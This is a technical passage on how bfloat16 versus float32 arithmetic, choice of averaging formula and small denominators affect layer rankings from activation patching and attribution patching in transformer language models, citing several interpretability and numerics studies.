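With this kind of score, an error in the contrast can change the order of the layers even if the contrast keeps its sign, because the score depends on how close each effect is to the contrast. For example, if two layers have effects of 0.8 and 1.1 and the contrast is 1.0, they score 0.80 and 0.90, so the second layer ranks higher. If the contrast is 0.9, the same effects score 0.89 and 0.78, so the first layer ranks higher.

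### Averaging over prompts

Researchers seldom stop at one prompt, and once they combine several, the contrast can affect the order even with the plain score. Here are two invented prompts:

| | Contrast | Effect of layer 10 | Effect of layer 14 | Score of layer 10 | Score of layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 |
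| Mean of the scores | | | | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Mean effect over mean contrast | | | | 0.49 | 0.26 |

If we calculate a score for each prompt and average the scores, layer 14 wins easily. If we average the effects and the contrasts first and then divide, layer 10 does. The two formulas differ in how they weight the prompts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{e_j}{c_j} \qquad\text{against}\qquad \frac{\sum_j e_j}{\sum_j c_j} = \sum_j \frac{c_j}{\sum_k c_k}\cdot\frac{e_j}{c_j}$$

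Here $e_j$ is a layer's effect on prompt $j$ and $c_j$ is that prompt's contrast. The left formula weights all prompts equally, while the right one weights each prompt by its contrast, which reduces prompt 2's weight from 50% to 1.2%.

Both averages are valid in exact arithmetic. The mean of the scores is the share of the contrast that a layer restores on an average prompt, and the ratio of the means is the share it restores of the total contrast. But they differ greatly in their sensitivity to errors. An error of 0.05 in layer 14's effect on prompt 2 moves the mean of the scores by 0.5 and the ratio of the means by only 0.012. Errors of that size are common when the final logits are in bf16.

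Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same sensitivity in published work. They re-examined a well-known circuit (a set of connected model parts) that researchers had identified in GPT-2 for completing sentences such as "John gave the bag to". The original study averaged the margins across prompts, then calculated the percentage of the full model's margin that the circuit recovers, and got 87%. When Miller and colleagues calculated the percentage for each prompt and then averaged, they got a substantially higher figure.

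A few single prompts gave percentages in the tens of thousands. The denominator here is the full model's margin, not a contrast, so a small margin directly inflates the percentage. A circuit with a margin of 3 would score 10,000% on a prompt where the full model's margin is 0.03. The paper does not list the denominators behind its outliers, but small margins seem the most likely cause.

*The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models do arithmetic and check it, adds connections to a circuit 20 at a time until the average of the per-prompt percentages lies between 99% and 101%. In a set of 1,000 prompts, one nearly tied prompt at 10,000% would raise that average by about 10 points, which could change which connections end up in the circuit.

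Differences in formula can also be confused with differences in precision. Li and colleagues measure how well heads chosen on one task work on another, using a ratio of averages in their bf16 study and an average of ratios in their fp32 study. They rightly keep the two studies separate, since a difference between the figures could come from either the formula or the precision.

Averaging first is usually safer, but when some prompts have positive contrasts and others have negative ones, the mean contrast can be close to zero even if no single contrast is.

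A common alternative is to drop prompts with small denominators. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) does this in a patching test on Qwen2.5-7B, keeping 229 of 256 prompt pairs on one task. The cut-off has to suit the precision. Li and colleagues flag contrasts below 0.01 in their fp32 checks, which is reasonable at that precision. For a single prompt with bf16 logits between 16 and 32, the same cut-off would flag only contrasts of exactly zero, because the smallest nonzero contrast is 0.125.

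*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has a better rule than a fixed cut-off. It reports a ratio only if the confidence interval for the denominator excludes zero. One of its denominators has an interval from 0.0155 to 0.0376. Most fixed cut-offs would reject a denominator this small, but it is measured precisely enough for the ratio to be usable. The interval comes from resampling the data, so it would include rounding errors that vary from prompt to prompt but miss an error that shifts every prompt in the same direction.

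Dropping small-margin prompts also limits the layer ranking to prompts with large margins. The model may rely on different layers for the discarded prompts.

### Two theorems on error and gaps

Li and colleagues prove two results that use the same algebra. They rank attention heads rather than layers, but the first result applies to the set of all heads in a layer, so it covers the layer's attention part but not its MLP.

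Theorem 4.2 concerns the difference between direct logit attribution and intervention. Let $\Delta$ be the contrast, averaged over prompts, and let $F$ be the total attribution of a set of heads, which is the sum of their direct contributions to the contrast. Let $N$ be how much the contrast falls when the researcher ablates the set. If the rest of the model simply passed the contributions along, $N$ would equal $F$. The two can differ because later layers and the final rescaling respond nonlinearly. The theorem assumes that they differ by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$, with a similar limit for patching. Li and colleagues stress that this is an assumption and does not follow from the residual stream being a sum.

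The normalised ablation score is $1 - |\Delta - N|/|\Delta|$, which is the function $g_\Delta$ from above with $u = N$. By the triangle inequality,

$$|g_\Delta(N) - g_\Delta(F)| \;\le\; \frac{|N - F|}{|\Delta|} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{int}}}{|\Delta|}$$

The same bound holds for their patching scores and for the weighted average of the two kinds of score. With a mismatch of 0.1, the score can be off by 0.05 if the contrast is 2.0 and by 0.5 if the contrast is 0.2. The contrasts in their bf16 experiments ranged from 0.24 to 3.18 across four prompt orderings, so the same mismatch could distort the score about 13 times as much in the ordering with the smallest contrast as in the one with the largest.

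This theorem does not include rounding, and $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$ would be present even in exact arithmetic. But the first inequality holds for any two numbers, whatever makes them differ. If we replace $F$ with the exact ablation effect and $N$ with the rounded one, the inequality gives the rounding error in the effect divided by the contrast.

That substitution still treats the contrast as exact. In a bf16 run the contrast has its own error, and for the plain patching score we need one more term:

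$$\left|\frac{\hat e}{\hat c} - \frac{e}{c}\right| \;\le\; \frac{|\hat e - e|}{|\hat c|} + \left|\frac{e}{c}\right|\cdot\frac{|\hat c - c|}{|\hat c|}$$

The added term grows with the score, so an error in the contrast distorts the highest-scoring layers most, though it rescales all the scores on a prompt by the same factor. When a method gives each item its own denominator, errors in the denominators can reorder the items. *MCIR* (2026), which ranks input features by a ratio of information measures, excludes features whose denominators are close to zero and requires the error to be at most a quarter of the smallest denominator allowed. Under those conditions, it shows that two features can swap places only if their true scores differ by at most twice the resulting error in the scores.

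Theorem 4.3 asks how many prompts a researcher needs to find the right shortlist. She measures the attribution of each of $M$ heads on $n$ independent pairs of prompts and takes the averages. Suppose that the scores vary between pairs no more wildly than a normal distribution with standard deviation $\nu$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every average is within

$$\eta = \nu\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2M/\delta)}{n}}$$

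of its true value. The proof bounds the chance of a large error for one head and then adds up these chances over all $M$ heads. If the gap between ranks $m$ and $m+1$ exceeds $2\eta$, the researcher recovers exactly the right top $m$. Heads count by absolute score here, so one that pushes strongly against the answer can make the list.

For 24 candidates, $\nu = 0.5$ and 95% confidence, separating two ranks that differ by 0.1 takes about 1,370 prompt pairs. Halving the gap quadruples that number. Adding candidates has a much smaller effect. With 384 heads and the same 0.1 gap, it takes about 1,930 pairs.

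A researcher rarely knows $\nu$ in advance. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) avoids this problem with procedures that estimate the variances during sampling. One of them keeps sampling until it verifies the top $K$ features at a chosen error rate, or returns "Failed to verify" if the budget runs out first.

This theorem is about sampling error, and only part of it applies to rounding error. The step from an error bound to a safe shortlist is the twice-the-error rule again, which works for any source of error. The square root of $n$ comes from averaging independent errors that centre on zero. Rounding errors on different prompts may behave this way, as assumed in the example with layers 10 and 14. But if a format or kernel shifts one layer's effect in the same direction on every prompt, adding more prompts won't remove that error.

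If $\beta$ is the largest rounding error that could remain in any layer's average, the gap has to exceed $2(\eta + \beta)$. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.02$, the threshold is 0.14, compared with 0.10 if there were no rounding error. Using more prompts can lower it towards 0.04, but lowering it further requires more accurate arithmetic.

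## Do bfloat16 and float32 runs point to different layers?

No published study appears to have tested this directly by running the same patching sweep on the same model and prompts in both formats and comparing the layer rankings. This is surprising because the test takes little compute. A sweep over 24 layers needs only 26 forward passes per prompt pair in each format. Li and colleagues studied bfloat16 and float32 separately, but the results can't be used for this comparison because the two studies use different formulas.

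Several other papers do combine layers and number formats, but they address a different question:

| | Attributing a behaviour | Attributing a precision difference |
|---|---|---|
| Runs compared | Two prompts in one format | One prompt in two formats |
| What the layer should explain | Why the model prefers Paris to Rome | Why the two runs give different numbers |
| Size of the difference | Tenths of a logit to several logits | Often a few hundredths of a logit |

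The two kinds of attribution can point to different layers without contradicting each other. For example, layer 14 might supply the landmark's country while adding very little rounding error, and the final rescaling of the residual stream might add a lot of rounding error on every prompt.

### Swapping hidden states between formats

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, by Du, Khan and colleagues, contains the most detailed experiment of this kind, a comparison of bf16 with fp16. They ran TinyLlama-1.1B, a 22-layer chat model, on 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and always chose the most likely token. On 59 problems, the bf16 and fp16 outputs differed in at least one token.

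Fp16 is a reasonable stand-in for fp32 here. Keeping the bf16 weights but doing the arithmetic in fp32 raised the share of answers that matched the fp16 run from 41% to 82%, so most of the disagreement came from the bf16 arithmetic. Some of the rest came from the stored weights, which round differently in the two 16-bit formats.

For each of the 59 problems, Du and colleagues went to the first token on which the runs disagreed and recomputed that step in a single pass over all the preceding text. The disagreement reappeared in 34 cases. They then reran those 34 in bf16, but replaced the hidden states after one layer with those from the fp16 run and left the remaining layers in bf16. They counted the replacement as a fix if it changed the top token to the one the fp16 run had chosen.

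| Where the fp16 state went in | Cases fixed, out of 34 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 10 | 29.4% |
| Layer 0 | 16 | 47.1% |
| Layer 5 | 10 | 29.4% |
| Layer 10 | 13 | 38.2% |
| Layer 15 | 16 | 47.1% |
| Layer 20 | 12 | 35.3% |
| Layer 21 (the last) | 22 | 64.7% |
| Final rescaling | 24 | 70.6% |

Grafts at layers 0 to 20 fixed about 36% of cases on average. Du and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes mainly from the last layer and the final rescaling.

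Layer 21 leads layer 0 by only six cases in that ranking. Layer 0 also leads layer 5 by six cases, and the paper treats that difference as noise, describing the rates below layer 21 as flat.

Because every graft used the same 34 cases, a fair test counts the cases that one graft fixed and the other did not. The published totals do not include these counts. If layer 21 fixed every case that layer 0 fixed and six more, an exact two-sided test gives p = 0.03. If the two grafts overlapped as little as the totals allow, layer 21 alone fixed 18 cases and layer 0 alone fixed 12, which gives p = 0.36. Layer 21 fixed ten more cases than layer 20, which gives a p-value between 0.002 and 0.12, depending on the overlap. None of these p-values corrects for choosing layer 21 after seeing all the results.

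The design also favours late layers. A graft at layer 21 replaces the result of all 22 layers and leaves only the final rescaling and the output projection in bf16, whereas a graft at layer 0 leaves 21 more layers in bf16. The later graft should therefore fix more cases even if every layer adds the same amount of error. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), which patches between runs with and without a learned prefix, leaves out the final layer for a similar reason, because patching the answer token there nearly reproduces the other run's logits.

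But this does not explain the whole pattern. If each layer added an equal share of the error, the fix rate should climb steadily with depth. Instead, a graft at layer 20, which left only one layer to run in bf16, did about as well as one at the embedding, so something seems to change in the last layer.

### Where the near-tie appears

Du and colleagues used the logit lens to see what changes. This method applies the output projection to the hidden state after an intermediate layer, which shows the token the model would choose if it stopped there. They applied it to all 100 problems, at the first differing token if the answers diverged and otherwise at a randomly chosen step.

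| After layer | Formats share a top token (diverged) | Margin (diverged) | Margin (agreed) | Top token is already the final one (diverged / agreed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 94.9% | 0.075 | 0.148 | 7% / 49% |
| 18 | 93.2% | 0.288 | 0.921 | 34% / 76% |
| 20 | 96.6% | 0.329 | 2.056 | 39% / 90% |
| 21 | 76.3% | 0.039 | 5.733 | 100% / 100% |

Here the margin is the gap between the top two tokens at a given layer. The last layer widens it from about 2 to almost 6 when the formats agree, but shrinks it from 0.33 to nearly zero when they diverge. In 61% of the diverged cases, the top token after layer 20 was not the one the bf16 run output, so the last layer was still changing which token ranked first.

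The rounding error itself does not jump in the same way. On the first generated token, the distance between the bf16 and fp16 hidden states grew roughly linearly with depth and stayed below 1.3% of their size at every layer. After the last layer, the distance was, if anything, slightly smaller at tokens where the two formats' outputs diverged (1.02) than where they agreed (1.14).

The disagreement most likely appears at the last layer because the two candidate tokens' scores become almost equal there. A small error that made no difference at layer 20 is then enough to determine the result. This pattern reflects the model's behaviour on these prompts as much as its arithmetic, and on other prompts the scores might become almost equal earlier.

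Ties may also explain why most grafts changed nothing. In 25 of the 34 cases, the bf16 margin was below 0.001, which in practice means two equal logits. A program breaks such a tie by a fixed rule, so its choice stays the same until one of the logits moves to a neighbouring bf16 value. For logits between 8 and 16, neighbouring values are 0.0625 apart, but a typical logit differed by only 0.026 between the formats, so many grafts would leave the tie in place. Du and colleagues instead describe bf16 arithmetic as an "attractor" that pulls the run back to its original token.

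Some of the paper's figures seem inconsistent. The paper gives the typical margin of the diverged cases as 0.039 in one passage and zero in another. Since 30 of the 59 were exact ties, the median must be zero, and 0.039 may be a mean. The 76.3% agreement at layer 21 also looks too high, because the formats disagreed in 34 of the 59 recomputed steps, which would leave 42% agreement. Different ways of breaking ties might explain this. The broad pattern looks more reliable than the individual values because it also appeared on two programming benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-3B, the margins were 0.088 in the diverged cases and 7.9 in the others.

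### The exact condition for a reversal

Du and colleagues also state exactly when a change of format alters the top token. Let $a$ be the top token in one run and $b$ any other token, with logits $z_a$ and $z_b$. Let $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ be the amounts by which these logits change in the other run. If neither run has an exact tie, the top token changes if and only if some $b$ satisfies

$$\delta_b - \delta_a > z_a - z_b$$

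For example, suppose that $a$ leads by 0.10. If $a$ rises by 0.03 and $b$ rises by 0.15, then $b$ gains 0.12 on $a$ and overtakes it. The condition only rearranges the statement that $b$'s new logit exceeds $a$'s, but unlike Wu and Xu's condition, it is exact. A researcher needs both runs to apply it, because it depends on how each logit moved.

The same algebra applies to layers. Let $e_{10}$ and $e_{14}$ be two layer effects in an fp32 run, with layer 14 ahead, and let $\delta_{10}$ and $\delta_{14}$ now be the changes in those effects when the sweep runs in bf16. Layer 10 overtakes layer 14 if and only if

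$$\delta_{10} - \delta_{14} > e_{14} - e_{10}$$

The previous section's rule, which requires a gap of more than twice the largest error, covers the worst case of this condition.

A direct test would measure the left-hand side, which depends on how differently rounding affects the two patched runs. A graft between bf16 and fp16 does not measure that difference, because it involves one prompt and no patch from a second.

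### Which layers add the most rounding error?

*Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek, 2026) measured how much each layer contributes to the total error. It ran GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in bf16 and fp16, with three text lengths and three seeds, for a total of 18 runs. In each run, it took the eight passages on which the final hidden state was furthest from its fp32 value. It then replaced one low-precision layer at a time with its fp32 version and recorded how much closer the final state came to the fp32 result.

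The purpose was to check a formula that predicts this ranking without running the model in fp32. In simplified notation, the predicted contribution of layer $l$ is

$$G_l = \frac{M_l}{\lVert X_L \rVert}\,\prod_{k=l+1}^{L}(1+\rho_k)$$

where $M_l$ estimates the rounding error that the layer adds, $X_L$ is the final hidden state, and $\rho_k$ describes how strongly layer $k$ responds to a change in its input. The product estimates how much the later layers can amplify the error. If every $\rho_k$ were 0.1 in a 12-layer model, an error in the first layer could count almost three times as much as an equal error in the last.

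The predicted and measured rankings agreed only loosely:

| Measure of agreement | Result | Expected by chance with 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.36 | 0 |
| Pairs of layers in the right order | 64% | 50% |
| Top layer identified | 26% | 8% |
| Overlap of the top three | 51% | 25% |
| Overlap of the top five | 62% | 42% |

The chance levels, which are not from the paper, assume the 12-layer version of GPT-2 and random guessing. The formula clearly beats chance, but it misses the most important layer about three times out of four.

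The correlation of 0.36 measures how well a formula for rounding error agrees with an experiment on rounding error, not how well bf16 and fp32 rankings agree. A perfect formula would have scored 1 and a useless one 0, regardless of how much bf16 changed the behavioural attributions.

Baek's results help answer a question left open by the input-nudging experiment of Islam and colleagues: whether it matters where an error enters. When Baek dropped the amplification term from the formula, the correlation between the predicted and actual total error fell from 0.37 to 0.21 on average, and it fell in 17 of the 18 runs. The later layers therefore seem to affect how much an error contributes to the total. But Baek measured the distance between whole hidden states, and the margin changes only with the part of that distance that lies along the difference between the two answers' output vectors. The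 layer that moves the final state most therefore need not be the one that moves the margin most.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, looked for the layers where bf16 and fp16 drift apart on inputs that they had optimised to make the two formats disagree. With these inputs, a model refuses a harmful request in one format and complies in the other. The researchers recorded the output of every module in the pass that produces the first new token and computed its mean absolute difference $\mu_i$ between the formats. They then compared each module with the largest earlier difference:

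$$\text{lift}_i = \frac{\mu_i - \max_{k<i}\mu_k}{\max_{k<i}\mu_k}$$

(Their version adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Across four models, the lift peaked at the first layer, the query and key projections of the early attention layers, the final normalisation and the output projection. The query and key projections produce the vectors used to calculate attention scores.

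These peaks are weak evidence about which modules matter, since the method involves no intervention. The measure also depends on the scale of a module's output. If one module produces numbers ten times larger than any before it, with the same relative rounding error, its lift is 9 even though its arithmetic is no less accurate. Early modules can get a high lift more easily because they have fewer predecessors to exceed. Wang and colleagues count the top 5% of lifts as critical, which selects some modules in every model, however small the differences are.

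Still, the final normalisation and output projection stand out both here and in the TinyLlama experiment, which used ordinary prompts and a different method. That overlap supports paying attention to the last steps of the calculation. The early attention layers lack similar support, since TinyLlama grafts at the sampled early layers fixed between 29% and 47% of cases, with no clear trend.

### Errors that a layer sweep can miss

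In a layer sweep, the researcher assumes that what they are looking for passes through the activations they replace. This assumption can fail in a transformer because attention lets a token take information from other positions.

When a model generates text, attention in each layer uses a key vector and a value vector from every earlier token. Programs usually store these vectors in a **key-value cache** to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Suppose rounding has slightly changed the value vector that layer 18 stores for the fifth token. If a researcher replaces the newest token's hidden state after layer 14, the stored vector is unchanged, so layer 18 reads it and reintroduces the error. Replacing the hidden state after layer 20 instead would remove the effect from the newest token, but she might then conclude that the error arose near layer 20. Layer 18 would also read the same faulty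 vector again when the model generates the next token.

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Equivalence* that such differences reside in the cache. They ran Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K in fp16, once with a cache and once recomputing everything at each step. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but add numbers in different orders. All 31,500 pairs of answers differed. In a separate comparison on 600 examples per model, running both methods in fp32 eliminated every token difference.

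Chodavarapu and Xu then tried to repair the difference by patching hidden states from the cached run into the cache-free run at the first generation step. They did this for the 600 examples per model with the largest divergence, and scored each patch by how much it reduced the KL divergence, which measures how much the two runs' token probabilities differ. The median recovery from patching a single layer was −0.02%. Patching all layers together made the divergence slightly worse, with mean recoveries of −5.3% for Llama, −2.6% for Mistral and −2.9% for Gemma. They conclude that the difference is in the cache and not in the residual stream.

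The patching result does not establish this, because the experiment could hardly have produced a large recovery. Replacing the state after the last layer should make the first step match almost perfectly. But each example continues for up to 32 steps, and a program without a cache recomputes everything from the tokens at each step, so the patch can affect later steps only through the token chosen at the first step. If the score averages over all 32 steps, as it seems to, and the divergence is spread evenly across them, repairing one step perfectly would recover only about 3%.

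Some of the differences are also too large for rounding alone to explain. After Llama's first layer, the hidden states of the two runs had a cosine similarity of 0.49, which for vectors of equal length means the difference is about as long as the vectors themselves. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports a median difference of only 0.16% between fp32 and fp16 hidden states at the end of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B. The most likely explanation is that the runs were already processing different text. In the median example, they chose different tokens at the first step, and the hidden states were compared at the next step. The average KL divergence was also above 10 in the main experiment but only about 0.11 in the comparison with fp32, where about 1% of the fp16 tokens changed.

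Du and colleagues provide better evidence for the role of the cache because they swapped the cache itself. They ran TinyLlama in each format up to the first differing token, then computed that token with the other format's cache. The bf16 model switched to the fp16 token in 28 of the 59 cases when given the fp16 cache, and the fp16 model switched in 21 when given the bf16 cache. The stored keys and values therefore account for some of the disagreements but not all.

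Attribution studies of a single token have the same blind spot, because later layers still read keys and values from all the prompt positions. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, patching all the prompt tokens at layer 35 of a 40-layer Qwen model removed 80% of the change that a learned prefix had caused in the model's answers, while patching only the answer token removed 5%. A researcher who patched only the answer token could easily conclude that layer 35 was irrelevant.

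### What follows for an ordinary layer ranking

The TinyLlama results suggest that most of the bf16 error arises in the last steps of the calculation. If so, it would affect every layer's attribution score, not only the last layer's, because every patched run in a sweep passes through the final rescaling and the output projection. In the earlier example, the final rounding alone reversed the order of layers 10 and 14.

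It also would not mean that the last layer is responsible for the behaviour under study. A high score in a precision graft shows that correcting the numbers at that depth changes which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Only a comparison between prompts can test whether that layer holds the information that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

The measured errors do give a rough idea of which gaps between layers are at risk. In TinyLlama, a typical logit differed by 0.026 between formats. Comparing two patched layers involves two margins, and so four logits. If the four errors are independent and of that size, the typical error in the gap is

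$$0.026 \times \sqrt{4} \approx 0.05$$

Two layers whose effects differ by half a logit should then keep their order on almost every prompt, but two that differ by 0.03, as in the Eiffel Tower example, could easily swap. For Wu and Xu's bf16 runs with unfused attention, the same calculation gives about 0.7, which is probably too high because shifts shared by all logits cancel. Neither figure is a measured rate of reordering.

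Runs in the two formats can give the same answer and still rank the layers differently, as the earlier rounding example showed. TinyLlama chose the same first token after the prompt in bfloat16 and float32 on all 100 problems, with an average margin of 0.70, but two layers whose scores differed by 0.03 could still have swapped ranks.

Raising the precision of only part of the model may not reproduce the fp32 result either. When Du and colleagues recomputed the output projection in fp32 at steps with a margin below 0.001, the share of identical bf16 and fp16 answers rose from 41% to 63%. When they also computed the final rescaling in fp32, the share fell to 44%. Answers ran up to 256 tokens, and a single changed token counted as a disagreement, so the drop does not show that the wider correction made any one margin less accurate. The figures do show that a partly upgraded model's output can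 depend on which parts run in fp32, so a researcher who wants an fp32 ranking should run the entire sweep in fp32.

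## Are gradient-based attributions less stable than direct interventions?

Activation patching needs only forward passes, but attribution patching also needs a gradient. In at least one family of models, the gradients in the early layers change almost completely between bf16 and fp32. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared attribution-patching scores across the two formats, so the effect on layer rankings has to be inferred from studies of gradients and from studies of attribution in only one format.

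### Where rounding enters the formula

In the attribution-patching formula, let $d$ be the activation difference and $g$ the gradient, so that a layer's score is

$$\hat{\Delta}_l = \sum_i d_i\, g_i$$

If each $d_i$ is off by $\alpha_i$ and each $g_i$ by $\gamma_i$, the score is off by roughly

$$\sum_i \left(\alpha_i\, g_i + d_i\, \gamma_i\right)$$

plus whatever rounding adds during the multiplication and the sum.

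Errors in $d$ come from the forward states, and the subtraction increases their relative size. For example, bf16 stores 4.05 as 4.0625 and 4.00 exactly. The difference becomes 0.0625 instead of 0.05, a 25% error, even though rounding changed 4.05 by only 0.3%.

Errors in $g$ have two sources. The first is rounding in the backward pass, which computes the gradient from the last layer to the first. The second is error in the forward states, which the backward pass uses because a layer's response to a small change depends on the values it is processing. Errors in these states would make the gradient wrong even if the backward pass were exact.

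Nanda computes the score with one line of code that subtracts, multiplies and sums stored arrays. If the arrays are in bf16, the program rounds every product and the total to bf16. Converting the arrays to fp32 first removes this error and takes almost no extra compute.

Activation patching subtracts one margin from another, so rounding the final logits can reverse the order of two layers, as in the earlier example. Attribution patching avoids this problem because it uses the gradient of the margin instead. That gradient is exactly 1 for one logit and −1 for the other, whatever their values, so rounding them does not change the score. When the rest of the gradient is accurate, attribution patching in bf16 could therefore rank small effects more reliably than activation patching in bf16.

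### Gradients in Gemma-4

Lee tested how accurate bf16 gradients are in three sizes of Gemma-4, an open model family from Google, and in Qwen3.8-27B. Lee fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's projections and leaves the original weights fixed. At the first training step, Lee computed the gradient of the loss on a correct answer in both bf16 and fp32, using the same weights. Lee then compared the two gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

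The main prompts asked the model to locate a lesion in CT scans. They had 2,400 to 3,600 tokens, most of them image tokens. Lee divided each model's layers into six equal blocks. In Gemma-4-12B, which has 48 layers, the median similarity was 0.02 and 0.01 in the two lowest blocks and at least 0.98 in the top three. The early layers gave varied results across models and prompts:

| Model | Prompt | Similarity in the early layers |
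|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | Short text, 200–350 tokens | Median about 0.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Text padded to about 730 tokens | Median 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Text padded to about 2,260 tokens | −0.47 to 0.36, median −0.13 |
| Gemma-4-31B | CT images | −0.41 to 0.04 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Ordinary photographs | −0.04 to 0.15 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Text padded to about 2,170 tokens | −0.41 to 0.40 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | CT images | 0.08 to 0.96 |
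| Qwen3.8-27B | CT images | 0.67 to 0.93 |

"Early layers" means the lowest sixth of the layers, or the lowest quarter in the padded 12B rows. All models except Gemma-4-12B used weights compressed to 4 bits, with bf16 or fp32 arithmetic.

Long prompts are enough to cause the problem without images. Most published attribution studies use prompts of a few dozen tokens, so they may be much less affected, but agreement was well below perfect even for the short text prompts here. Lee could not explain why Qwen was largely unaffected.

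To find the source of the disagreement, Lee ran an fp32 backward pass on bf16 forward states. The resulting gradient almost exactly matched the bf16 gradient, with a similarity of at least 0.996. The disagreement therefore came from the forward states, so running only the backward pass in fp32 would not have helped.

The backward pass can cause large errors in other cases. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) tested fused attention kernels on eight inputs captured while training a 450-million-parameter model. Repairing only the kernel's forward pass still left the query gradient with a median error, relative to a 64-bit reference, of 219% of the gradient's length. Correcting the backward pass as well cut the error to 0.34%. On inputs from two other training runs, every kernel was about as accurate as bf16 allows, so this failure depends on the state of the model.

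Lee mostly measured gradients with respect to trainable weights, but also measured gradients with respect to each layer's output, which attribution patching uses. On image prompts, the bf16 and fp32 gradients agreed from the last layer down to layer 21, with a median similarity of 0.96. The similarity then fell to 0.6 at layer 19 and 0.2 at layer 17. An attribution sweep over this model could therefore produce sound scores for the late layers but mostly noise for the early ones.

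Whether that would happen also depends on $d$. If the clean and corrupted prompts share an image and differ only in later text, the activations at the image tokens are the same in both runs, so $d$ is zero there and an error in the gradient at those positions cannot affect the score. Lee did not compute attribution scores, so the size of the effect on a ranking is unknown.

### Is the fp32 gradient reliable?

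When two formats disagree this badly, the fp32 result could be wrong too. Lee tested this by adding artificial rounding error to the fp32 run. Every element $h$ of every layer's output except the last became

$$h\,(1 + \sigma\varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Lee then compared the gradient in layers 0 to 11 with the noise-free one on five image prompts.

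| Noise $\sigma$ | Runs with a similarity above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 25 of 25 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 8 of 10 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 3 of 10 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 1 of 10 |

The bf16 forward states differed from the fp32 ones by a median of 0.3% to 1.3% per token, which is 30 to 130 times the noise in the $10^{-4}$ row. The rounding steps in fp32 are 65,536 times smaller than in bf16. If the errors are smaller by the same factor, they are at most about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, and the gradient remained stable under errors of that size in every run.

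The noise only approximates rounding errors, which in a matrix multiplication depend on the size of the terms being added. A small result can therefore have a larger relative error than this test assumes. However, a more direct check supports the same conclusion. Switching to a different attention kernel in fp32, which changes the real rounding errors, produced gradients with a similarity of 0.99 or more to the originals on five image prompts.

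### Why more bits do not solve the problem

A calculation is **ill-conditioned** if a tiny change in its input causes a large change in its result, even when every step is exact. A function with very small, very fast ripples shows how a gradient can be ill-conditioned while the output is not:

$$f(x) = x + \frac{\sin(1000\pi x)}{1000\pi}, \qquad f'(x) = 1 + \cos(1000\pi x)$$

The gradient is 2 at $x = 1$ and 0 at $x = 1.001$. Suppose a patch moves $x$ to 2. Changing the starting point from 1 to 1.001 changes the true effect, which a direct intervention measures, only from 1 to 0.999, but it changes the gradient estimate from 2 to 0.

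A researcher could compute the value of 2 or 0 accurately with more bits, but neither is close to the true effect, because the gradient describes the function only over a distance much shorter than the patch.

Lee found something similar in Gemma-4-12B by moving the trainable weights a short distance against the fp32 gradient and comparing the actual fall in the loss with the predicted fall. With a step of length $10^{-5}$, the loss fell by 33% to 118% of the predicted amount. With a step of $10^{-4}$, on three of the five prompts it fell by at most 18% of the predicted amount or, in one case, rose. The steps changed weights rather than activations, but the results suggest that an accurate gradient could still give poor attribution scores here.

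The link between the two problems is curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the margin with respect to the activation. If rounding shifts the activation by $\eta$, the gradient shifts by about $H\eta$. The two errors in the score are then approximately

$$\text{rounding: } d^{\top} H \eta \qquad\qquad \text{linear approximation: } \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d$$

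The expression on the right is the quadratic term from *When Attribution Patching Lies*. Suppose the patch changes the activation by 30% of its length, rounding changes it by 1%, and the curvature is similar in both directions. The rounding error is then about a fifteenth of the linear error. This estimate is rough because rounding affects every layer and the approximation fails for very large curvature. But it suggests that where bf16 makes the gradient unreliable, attribution patching would often be unreliable in fp32 too.

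Lee's title, *More Bits Won't Fix It*, is also a claim about training. On one random seed, training in fp32 lowered the final validation loss from 0.364 to 0.332, but changing the backward pass in bf16 lowered it to 0.298. The fp32 run still had enormous gradient spikes.

### What the remedy changes

Lee traced the instability on image prompts to the MLPs of layers 19 to 21 at image tokens. When only those three layers used bf16 states, the similarity of gradients passed back from layer 21 to layer 11 fell to 0.07. It was 0.99 when layers 12 to 14 used bf16 states instead, and 0.93 when layers 15 to 18 did.

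The remedy is to **detach** these MLP outputs, which means treating them as constants during the backward pass while leaving the forward pass unchanged. After detaching, the gradient in layers 0 to 11 kept a similarity of at least 0.97 under noise of $10^{-4}$. The median agreement between bf16 and fp32 in those layers rose from −0.02 to 0.43, which is still poor. The average validation loss over four seeds fell from 0.336 to 0.296.

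However, the detached gradient is a different quantity, and its similarity to the standard fp32 gradient was only 0.01 to 0.35. Lee claims that it trains the model better but says that it is a biased estimate of the true gradient. An attribution score based on it would leave out every effect that passes through the detached MLPs.

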